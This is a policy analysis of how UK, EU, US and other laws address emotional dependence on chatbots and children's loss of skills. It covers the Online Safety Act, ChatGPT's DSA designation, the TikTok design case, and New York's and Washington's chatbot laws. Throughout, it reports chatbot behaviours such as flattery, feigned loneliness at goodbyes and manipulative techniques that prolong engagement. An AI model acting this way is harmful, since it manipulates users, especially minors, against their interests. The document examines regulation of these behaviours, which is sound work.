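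Suppose a 14-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night. The chatbot is kind, asks about school and says it will always be there. After six months, the child has stopped seeing friends. No message in the transcript falls into a named category of harmful content, and most would seem ordinary coming from a relative.

A lawyer could argue that affectionate messages fall into the residual category, since the Act allows for harm that comes from how often a person receives something. But Ofcom would then have to define these messages as a kind of harmful content, and the provider would have to protect children from them. The more sensible remedy is to change the chatbot's pattern of behavior, for example by having it accept a goodbye or encourage the child to see friends. The provider could do that without deciding that any particular sentence is harmful.

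The assessment of features that prolong use supports a better argument, because it concerns the child's use of the whole service. But the duties that follow are mainly about content, so a company could reasonably reply that more time on its app matters only if it exposes the child to more harmful material.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or can generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside it, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). The government's view, in DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), its July response to a public consultation, is that the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most. (DSIT is the UK's science and technology department.)

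These tests have little to do with how risky a chatbot is for its user. According to the copyright research centre CREATe, early in 2026 Ofcom continued to investigate the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but decided not to investigate xAI, which provides the standalone Grok app. In January Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, a companion service with 100,000 to 300,000 monthly UK users. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that the case concerned age checks for pornography. Ofcom would have had no comparable ground for a case about users who had become dependent on Novi's characters.

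Even when the Act covers a service, it may not cover everything the service's chatbot writes. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* raises the question of whether output from a chatbot the provider controls counts as regulated content. The Act's duties for social platforms apply to what users post. Output from a character that one user built and another talks to fits that description much better than output from a company's own assistant.

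Other UK law doesn't fill the gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the law firm AWO tested it against four scenarios, including one in which the user of a wellbeing assistant becomes dependent on it and withdraws from other people. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) reports that the two organisations struggled to find any effective way for that user to get redress. Medical device rules, for instance, apply only to products intended for a medical purpose, so a company can probably avoid them by marketing its chatbot as emotional support.

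### The UK's measures of 2026

In February 2026 the UK government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. Parliament gave ministers the power to do this in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and on 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use it. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers will put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation also covers AI agents and coding tools, the latter according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). Malouf's coding agent may therefore come under the Online Safety Act, but only to stop it from producing illegal material.

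Separate measures for under-18s come closer to addressing emotional dependence. In its June progress statement, also called *Growing up in the online world* (2026), DSIT promised to bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content. Other chatbots would have to keep sexually explicit features from children, and providers would have to check users' ages. The government also said it would restrict similar "intimate functionalities" on chatbots more widely.

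McStay (2026) points out in *Intimate Functionality* that nobody has defined that phrase. McStay and a colleague surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who used AI as a companion. 78% of them used ChatGPT, and romance and sex came last among their reasons, at around 5%. A rule about sexual role-play would miss nearly all of this use. Lawmakers could cover it with a rule about companionship, but they would have to say when a friendly assistant becomes a companion, and a well-funded developer could argue that its product falls just outside the definition. The survey also gives some reason not to restrict too much, since two-thirds of the teenagers said AI had no effect on their friendships and only 7% were withdrawing into these relationships.

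The Department for Education already has better wording in its standards for AI products used in schools, which CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) describes. The standards tell developers not to imply that a product has emotions and not to cultivate personal relationships with users. They also warn against flattery and designs that prolong use, and list phrases to avoid, such as "No one else will understand". An inspector could test for most of this, but the standards are for companies that supply schools and colleges, and a lonely teenager is more likely to use a chatbot at home. CMS also warns about outright bans, noting that after Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, smaller developers launched services to attract the teenagers it had turned away.

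In July DSIT went further and promised mandatory breaks for all chatbot users under 18. It described children's attachment to human-like chatbots as a novel harm that the government needs to address. Experts will advise on the length and frequency of the breaks, and later regulations will define which chatbots must have them. A mandatory break is stronger than a reminder that a teenager can dismiss, but no trial yet shows that it reduces dependence. Breaks would do even less to prevent the loss of skills, because a pupil can copy an evening's homework in a few minutes.

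These limits for under-18s were still commitments, not law, in early December 2026. On 7 December, ministers announced the first regulations from the same programme, which set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts from 26 May 2027. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026) lists further rules due by May 2027 on contact with strangers, livestreaming, overnight curfews and autoplay, but none on chatbot breaks or intimate functionalities.

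### Australia and the United States

Australia restricts sexual content on companion chatbots and is still developing a much broader duty of care. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, enforces codes that require companion chatbots either to stop generating sexually explicit material or to check users' ages. eSafety can also require companies to explain how they keep users safe, and two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, reported having no dedicated safety staff or moderators.

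The Australian government announced in November 2024 that it would legislate for a digital duty of care, and at the end of 2025 it was still consulting on the details. Woods is principal adviser to the Online Safety Act Network, which made a submission to the review behind the plan. The 2024 announcement proposed broad categories of harm, including harms to young people and harms to mental wellbeing. Emotional dependence clearly fits the second category, and neither category is defined by a type of content.

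The 2025 Senate text of the Kids Online Safety Act, a US bill, would require platforms to use reasonable care in any design feature to prevent listed harms to minors. The list includes compulsive use, which the bill, much like Vermont's law, defines as persistent use that significantly affects activities such as sleeping, socialising or learning. However, the bill mainly covers platforms for user-generated content, games, messaging and video streaming, so it would probably not cover a standalone chatbot.

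The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. A House version from late 2025 left out the duty of care. In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved several bills on children's online safety and AI. In *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* (2026), the campaign group CCDH expected a full Senate vote soon. The federal duty of care had not become law by then.

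### Would lost skill count as harm?

None of these texts mentions lost skills, but some could accommodate them more easily than others.

| Text | Would lost skill count? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and Perrin's proposal | Possibly, because its list of harms is open | Include services that talk to one user |
| UK Online Safety Act | Almost certainly not | Widen "harm", and cover harm from use as well as content |
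| Australia's planned duty | Possibly, as a harm to young people | Name learning or development as an interest the duty protects |
| US Kids Online Safety Act | Only if the use is compulsive | Drop that condition for learning, and include chatbots |

The UK Act needs the most rewriting. Adding "loss of a child's ability to learn" to its definition of harm would achieve little, because providers would still only have to assess harm from content, and a correct answer is not harmful in itself. Parliament would also have to replace harm "presented by content" with harm arising from use of the service, which would bring back much of what Woods and Perrin first proposed.

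The American wording and Vermont's law share a different problem. A duty triggered by compulsive use would protect a pupil who cannot stop using the chatbot, but not one who just finds it convenient. The experiments on lost learning mostly involve people who use chatbots for convenience.

Ministers are also inclined to treat educational products as safe. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) states that the government does not intend to apply its new rules for children to dedicated educational platforms. That exemption makes sense for a social media ban, because pupils need access to revision sites. But if ministers included it in a duty covering lost skills, it would exempt products like the plain chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, which was nominally a tutor.

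## How do the EU's risk assessments and audits of large platforms work?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to look for serious risks in their own design every year, reduce the risks they find, and pay an outside firm to check that they have done so. Unlike the UK's Online Safety Act, it covers harm to adults' mental well-being as well as children's, and the harm does not have to come from a particular kind of content. ChatGPT became one of these services on 31 August 2026, so OpenAI will soon have to meet these requirements for it. The Act does not mention lost skills, but a company could count them among the risks it assesses, at least for children.

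### The yearly cycle

The strictest duties apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates and supervises these services. In the year to mid-February 2026, 25 of them submitted risk assessments, according to the second yearly report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026), where national regulators work with the Commission. A companion app the size of Novi, which Ofcom is investigating, would fall far below the threshold even if its users became dependent on it.

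Article 34 of the Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) requires each company to assess risks that come from the "design or functioning" of its service and related systems, or from how people use the service. The company must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* sorts the listed risks into four groups. Three cover illegal content, fundamental rights, and elections and public security. The fourth covers gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

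Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against each risk, and its first example is changing the service's design. The Board distinguishes a risk of harm from harm that has occurred, and a company must act on the risk alone, without waiting for proof of harm.

Two further articles let outsiders look at the company's work. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and gives other researchers a right to the service's publicly accessible data. The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

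### How much of ChatGPT is covered

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that the Commission has put the chatbot in the same category as services that direct people to web pages. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI did not contest this classification.

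The media lawyer Tobias Mast points out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) that the Act lets search engines present their results in any format, so a chatbot's written answer can qualify as a search result. He expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with similar search functions once they have enough users.

OpenAI has four months to comply. Stanciuc gives the deadline as the end of November, but the European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, puts it in January 2027. OpenAI has published user figures and general transparency reports under the Digital Services Act, but its first risk assessment is not due until that deadline.

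The main dispute is whether that assessment must cover the whole chatbot or only its search function. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed, in a statement quoted by PYMNTS, that the 159.1 million figure covers only search. When a pupil pastes in an algebra problem, ChatGPT may well answer without searching. If the duties cover only search, OpenAI could leave such exchanges out of its assessment.

There are arguments for and against applying the duties to ChatGPT's chat function as well as its search function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe the duties as applying to the search function, and point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. But they also see a case for counting the chat function among the "related systems" that Article 34 covers. In *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a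 Search Engine*, Hoeijmakers (2026) emphasises that the Commission designated ChatGPT itself and said it could investigate the functions behind it. The Commission had not published the full decision when they wrote.

The broader reading makes more sense. ChatGPT searches automatically for some answers and not others, often within a single conversation, so a risk assessment limited to search-based answers would leave out much of what the same user reads. Even so, Hoeijmakers notes that the designation does not automatically extend to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or to OpenAI's service for outside developers. It could easily exclude an engineer like Malouf, who works through a coding agent, or a pupil whose homework app runs on an OpenAI model under another company's name.

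Some of the duties also fit chatbots badly, because lawmakers wrote the Act for services that spread other people's content. For example, very large services must offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling the user. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that switching off ChatGPT's memory might satisfy this rule, but the chatbot would still use whatever a person had revealed earlier in the same conversation, which can include a lot about their health or feelings.

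The EU also has an AI Act, and it is not settled which risks fall under which law. Mast suggests that the AI Act could cover risks from the underlying model, while the Digital Services Act covers the service as people use it. Lost skills and emotional dependence would then fall mostly under the Digital Services Act, since both develop through months of use.

### TikTok and the risk of design

The Commission's power to treat a product's design as a systemic risk, apart from any harmful content, is still unsettled. The main test is its case against TikTok, opened on 19 February 2024. The German digital-rights centre Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five preliminary findings in the case so far, two of which concern how the app holds people's attention (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026).

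On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users. According to its summary, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), these features shift users into "autopilot mode". The Commission had analysed TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, reviewed the scientific research and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it.

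A chatbot company has comparable information in its logs, which it could use to measure how often pupils ask only for the answer. Anthropic has already classified more than half a million student conversations in roughly this way. If the TikTok finding stands, a company that holds such figures will find it hard to justify a risk assessment that ignores them.

The Commission also found TikTok's existing protections ineffective. Users could easily dismiss the screen-time prompts, and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system. The criticism of dismissible prompts gives some support to the UK's plan for mandatory chatbot breaks rather than simple reminders, though the Commission has not shown that the stronger breaks it wanted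 would reduce compulsive use.

The finding of 6 November concerned what the Commission calls the "rabbit hole effect", in which TikTok recommends more videos about sadness or body image the more a user interacts with them. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials studied some 20,000 videos with advice from mental health specialists and system designers. They also obtained internal documents, but said they did not need the exact algorithm. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, and argued that such videos could appear harmless one at a time but still do damage through repetition.

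This reasoning would suit a chatbot better than anything in the UK's Online Safety Act, which requires the regulator to identify a kind of harmful content. A chatbot does a pupil no harm by solving one equation, but it might if it solves them for a year. The November finding still depends partly on what the videos are about. The February finding is the better precedent for lost skills because infinite scroll can keep someone on the app whatever the videos show.

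Officials told reporters that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed did not work, and that tapping "not interested" stopped having an effect after a while. They want recommendations to depend more on what users explicitly ask for and less on how long they watch. The Zentrum reports that the Commission also wants easier controls and regular testing of the algorithm, but that it has not explained what the tests should involve.

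For chatbots, explicit preferences would be a less reliable guide. A person who watches sad videos for hours may want something else, and asking them could reveal it. But a pupil who asks a chatbot for the answer has already stated a preference, and following it causes the problem. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the pupils who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less.

TikTok rejects both findings. A spokesperson called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026), and the company called the November one "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). TikTok can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the Board before it decides. The Commission had made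 no final decision on either finding by mid-November. The Zentrum estimates the possible fine at up to about €10 billion and notes that the Commission could order interim measures now if it thought users were at risk of serious harm.

After more than two and a half years, the Commission's case has not yet made TikTok change its feed. Part of the delay was a one-off, since officials say they spent much of that time building tools for investigating platforms. But a company with a popular product can earn a great deal while a case like this continues. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok's feed to argue for binding design rules. The proposed KIDS Act contains one, a ban on relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children, and officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired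 it.

### What the auditors check

A company chooses and pays its own auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the Act requires that the auditor has not sold the company related services in the previous year and that its fee does not depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is negative or includes comments, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

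The EU's detailed rules for these audits require "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence but not certainty. The large accounting firms that carried out many of the first audits worked to ISAE 3000, a general international standard for checking things other than company accounts. It covers how to gather evidence and reach a conclusion, but contains no test of whether an app makes people anxious or a chatbot leaves them less able to work alone. An auditor can easily confirm that a company carried out an assessment and consulted experts, but has no agreed measure for deciding whether the company should have rated a risk "medium" or "high".

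*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which grouped extended use, repeated exposure to similar videos, social comparison and dangerous challenges into one category. TikTok rated the category's overall risk medium-high before its protections and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's measure against rabbit holes spaces out videos that break no rule, so the number of removals cannot show whether that measure works.

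Isola also found that TikTok measured its tools for users by how many people adopted them, not by what the tools achieved. A chatbot company could easily do the same by reporting how many pupils opened its study mode. A regulator would need to know whether those pupils could then solve problems alone.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found similar weaknesses across several platforms and concluded that neither the assessments nor the audits dealt effectively with platform design. Facebook and Instagram treated well-being as relevant to several risks, but did not meaningfully consider how their own features might encourage harmful use. Snap's seven pages on well-being were mostly about risks from content.

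The TikTok case gives another reason to doubt the audits. The Commission's February summary of its evidence mentions TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, as well as the scientific literature, but no audit. The summary may be incomplete, but the Commission would have had good reason to mention the audits if they had found the problem with infinite scroll.

The law's wording is partly to blame. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, criticises the Act for requiring companies to manage risks to vaguely defined values that are open to dispute. This gives a company a lot of freedom to decide what its risks are, and the auditor it hires starts from that decision.

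*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* defends the vagueness. It argues that the Commission should not set substantive standards, because freedom of expression binds it directly, and that civil society should refine the standards through repeated rounds of assessment and criticism. This is a good argument where the risk comes from lawful speech, since few people would want officials to decide how many sad videos a platform may show. It is weaker for lost skills, because a regulator could require companies to measure whether pupils can solve equations without help, without judging anybody's opinions.

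The repeated rounds have also produced little agreement on what works. The Act requires the Board to identify best practices every year. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticised the Board's first report for summarising existing information without examining it. In its second report, in July 2026, the Board again declined to call any measure "best" or even "good", because the law is still at an early stage. It warned that many companies may adopt a measure because it is cheap or easy rather than because it helps users most.

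### Putting lost skills in a risk assessment

OpenAI could choose to include users' loss of skills in its first assessment, because the Act's list of risks is a minimum. Meta, for example, added its own category for deceptive and misleading material (Bernard, 2024, *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*). The practical problem is how the Commission could make OpenAI include loss of skills.

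For children, harm to long-term capabilities fits best under the protection of minors. The Act requires companies to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on this protection, and the effects do not have to be serious, as they do for well-being. Harm to learning is now foreseeable, since a large randomized experiment has found it. The Act's preamble adds a little support because it refers to content that may impair minors' "mental and moral development", and the ability to reason is plainly part of mental development.

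The company would next have to estimate how severe and how likely the harm is. The preamble suggests that it consider how many people a risk affects and how hard the harm is to reverse, so a small loss of learning could matter a great deal if it affected millions of pupils. OpenAI could cite the lower exam scores in the Turkish experiment, then use its own logs to estimate how many European teenagers use ChatGPT the way those pupils used the plain chatbot. It could not say how long the loss lasts, because nobody has measured that.

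Article 34 also requires companies to consider how their algorithms contribute to a risk. For a homework chatbot, the relevant design choice is whether it gives the full solution at once. OpenAI could make hints the default for under-18s who seem to be doing schoolwork, then test a sample of these students without the chatbot. If their unaided scores did not improve, it would have to try something else. It would also have to repeat the risk assessment before launching a feature that made copying much easier, such as an agent that logs in to a school's website and completes the exercises.

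The Commission would have a harder time if OpenAI refused. The preamble to the Act mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addiction, which gives the TikTok case a firm basis, but it does not mention the loss of skills. The Board's latest report comes close when it records that companies have noted effects on users' "productivity, mental stability, and attention span", but it presents these as results of compulsive use. As under Vermont's law, the difficulty is that a pupil who uses a chatbot for twenty minutes because it is convenient is not using it compulsively.

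OpenAI could also reply that a pupil who copies homework is healthy and content, so his mental well-being has not suffered. That is probably right on the ordinary meaning of "mental well-being". The Commission could instead rely on fundamental rights, because the Act covers all of them and the EU's Charter includes a right to education. But ChatGPT does not stop anyone from going to school, and a court might hesitate to find that a tool interferes with a child's education when the child chose to use it and the school could have banned it.

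The text protects adults less than minors. The heading on minors does not apply to them, so the Commission would have to show serious consequences for their mental well-being. It could plausibly do so for emotional dependence, especially where a user has withdrawn from friends and family. The Board's report identifies business models that maximise engagement as a risk factor. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT a week before the designation, so its assessment should consider whether it now has more reason to keep people talking. Malouf's lost fluency was unpleasant to discover during a coding test, but few lawyers would call it a serious consequence for mental well-being.

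## What do the laws that name dependence on AI require?

The Digital Services Act covers emotional dependence only through broad phrases such as "mental well-being". Since 2025, lawmakers in the United States, the EU and China have written rules specifically on people's attachment to chatbots. Most protect only minors. Some ban behaviour such as a chatbot acting hurt when a child says goodbye, while others require companies to find out whether their products put children at risk. Several of the rules below are still proposals.

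| Text | Who is protected | What it targets | Main duty | Enforcement and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Mostly minors | Long sessions, sexual content, self-harm | Send reminders, refer users to crisis services | Injured people can sue; in force since January 2026 |
| California, 2026 chatbot law | Children | Risks to children | Assess and reduce risks, submit to independent audits | Signed September 2026 |
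| New York, S9051B | Under-18s | Twelve "unsafe" companion features | Keep them from minors, check ages | Attorney general; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Washington, Senate text | Mostly minors | Techniques that prolong an emotional relationship | Take reasonable measures against them | Consumer protection law; effective date 1 January 2027 |
| US SAFE KIDS Act | Children | Risks from chatbots | Assess risks, submit to independent audits | Federal bill |
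| US House bill, July 2026 | Minors | Harmful features, emotional dependence | Disable the features, assess the risk regularly | Federal bill |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Under-18s | Simulated relationships, memory | Avoid or limit them, assess risks | AI Act authorities; proposal |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Consumers | Deceptive and addictive design | Keep it out of online interfaces | Commission and national authorities; proposal |
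| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Do not use it | AI Act authorities; applies since February 2025 |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Everyone | Dependence, extreme emotions | Detect them and intervene | Internet regulator; published as a draft |

### From reminders to banned behaviour

California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, was the first US law on companion chatbots written with child safety in mind, according to Rogers (2026) of the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A company must watch for signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also block sexually explicit content for minors and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An inspector can check all this from the company's logs, whether or not the reminders help users. But a company does not breach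 SB 243 if its chatbot pleads with a 14-year-old to stay, as long as the reminder appears on time.

New York's law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, directly regulates pleading by chatbots. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law defines a dozen features that companion chatbots may not use with anyone under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child, and it may not flatter the child or encourage secrecy. The law firm Fox Rothschild, summarising the bill that both houses passed, adds that a chatbot may not imply a professional relationship or claim to be an authority figure.

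New York's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Courts could also award damages, shut the chatbot down or order the company to destroy data. Providers must check users' ages and offer at least one way to do so without government identification, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

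The wording on flattery became broader as the bill advanced. As introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) barred a chatbot from putting flattery ahead of the user's safety. Fox Rothschild's summary of the passed bill lists flattery without that condition. This makes a breach easier to prove, because nobody has to show any danger to the child, but it also makes the rule harder to apply sensibly. If a chatbot tells a child "That was a clever way to factorise it", that could be flattery or decent teaching. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

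The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), the Senate's text of the legislation, requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. One of its eight examples is output designed to promote isolation or "inappropriate emotional dependence". Others include prompting a child to return for companionship, imitating a romance, acting lonely when a child wants to leave or delete the account, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

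Some of these behaviors are much easier to prove than others. An investigator could catch a chatbot that acts lonely by posing as a child and repeating De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test. Praise counts only if it is excessive and "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". Proving what it was designed for would probably require internal documents, which may not exist because a chatbot can learn to flatter from users' ratings without any employee deciding that it should.

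A company can also argue in its defense that its measures were reasonable even though some bad messages got through. Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules on what counts as reasonable measures.

In Washington, a breach counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law, which requires private plaintiffs to show an injury to their business or property. A teenager's family would therefore have a better case over money spent on the app than over months of isolation.

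### Which chatbots and which users

New York's January bill covered almost any generative chatbot open to the public, except those used only for customer service or inside a workplace. The Business Council of New York State called the bill's definition overly broad and said it would effectively ban minors from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The law Hochul signed is about "AI companions", but Fox Rothschild's summary describes these simply as systems that give ongoing, adaptive responses, which could include ChatGPT.

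Washington's text covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A general assistant that remembers its users probably qualifies. A company might try to escape the definition by dropping the memory, which would at least remove one thing that can deepen attachment.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) goes further and argues that it makes no sense for policy to separate companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design, however a product is marketed. A law limited to products sold as companions would miss the many teenagers in McStay's survey who turned to ChatGPT for company.

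The laws also differ in what a company must know about a user's age. Washington's extra protections for minors apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors, so a company has a reason not to ask users their age. New York requires age checks. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would apply its protections unless the company has established that the user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The EU rule would be the hardest to evade, but adults who do not want to prove their age would get a chatbot designed for children.

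### Assessments and audits

In September 2026, California enacted another law on the subject. It requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year, publish the results and submit to independent audits, Xinhua reports. According to Levy, they must also show how they tried to eliminate those risks. The law does not depend on a list of forbidden messages. The governor signed other bills at the same time, and the package includes limits on chatbot sessions, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

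Two bills in Congress take a similar approach. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require chatbot providers to assess and reduce risks to children before launch, before major updates and once a year. It also calls for independent audits and would ban advertising targeted at children. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (2026), from Senator Curtis's office, gives unhealthy emotional dependence as one reason for the bill. The second bill, from two House Democrats, would explicitly require developers to assess regularly whether their products foster dependence, and to disable harmful design features for minors, according to Whitford (2026) of the news service MLex.

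A regulator could establish within a day whether a company had published the required assessment. Judging the assessment's quality is much harder, as the EU's audits of large platforms have shown. For example, a chatbot company could report that few users complain of dependence, although dependent users are among the least likely to complain. California's auditors will need an agreed measure, such as how well users manage during a week without the chatbot.

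A third bill in Congress would help produce such a measure. The *Addictive Design Act Section by Section*, from Representative Balint's office, describes $3 million for research into how chatbots affect young people's mental health. Companies would have to give approved researchers the data they need, and could face a penalty of up to $10 million for refusing. The sum is small, but access to the companies' records may be more useful to researchers than the money.

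### The EU's proposed KIDS Act

The European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September 2026. Article 14 would require chatbot companies to avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duties are the same for companions and "general conversational chatbots" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*), so a company would gain little by arguing that its product is only an assistant.

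This wording covers harm that builds up over many individually harmless messages, which the UK's Online Safety Act has trouble reaching. Roeingh imagines an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. Article 14 concerns the design of that relationship rather than any single message.

The word "likely" is ambiguous. It could mean that a typical child would become dependent, or only that the design makes dependence more common. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, chatbots that sought a relationship raised the share of people showing a possible sign of dependence by about four percentage points. A design with that effect would be lawful on the first reading but might not be on the second. The second reading is better suited to a product used by several million teenagers, because four percentage points of them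 is a lot of people. The final text should make clear which reading applies.

Even then, that trial tested only adults. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, so a company would need evidence for more than one age group. He also notes that a chatbot can seem like a friend without calling itself one, because training can make models warm and agreeable. Article 14 does not expressly address training, but its duty covers the system's behaviour. A company would therefore probably still have to change a model that behaved this way, though the proposal does not specify how.

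Companies would have to assess these risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Monitoring is essential because attachment that takes six months to form will not show in a test before launch. Yet the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from the monitoring duty. The EU generally counts a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and modest turnover, and a few dozen people can run a popular companion app. The exemption would make more sense if it depended on the number of young users.

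For children under 13, Article 14 relies on parents to switch a chatbot on and control its use. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this will work. In a survey of French families, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Among users of that age, 14% said they confided in these tools. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to guide their children's use. Parents who do not know that a child confides in a chatbot are unlikely to restrict it for that reason.

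The authorities that supervise the AI Act, including the Commission's AI Office where relevant, would enforce Article 14. OpenAI would then answer to them for ChatGPT's effect on a child's attachment, and to the Commission under the Digital Services Act for systemic risks to minors. Under the proposal, the authorities would have to coordinate.

### Rules that also protect adults

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort the behaviour of people of any age. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

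An AI companion that pretended to be suffering so that a user would hand over their savings could well breach Article 5. Pretending to be sad at a goodbye is also deceptive, but in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment such messages delayed people so briefly that a regulator would struggle to call the effect significant harm. Dependence that grows out of ordinary kindness is even harder to fit under the ban, because the companion may not have used any manipulative technique. Loneliness also does not clearly fit the vulnerabilities the article lists. Roeingh observes that the AI Act's drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

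The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would ban online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms, while the new one would apply to any business with an online interface. It would clearly cover a standalone companion app that begged a widower not to cancel his subscription. The proposal also updates the legal test of vulnerability to include a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which could include bereavement.

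Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their binding articles. Under the Digital Fairness Act, a breach of one of its new, specific duties would automatically count as unfair, so authorities would not also have to prove that the practice had changed what a consumer bought or agreed to. The maximum fine in cases the Commission handles would be 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, but Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it.

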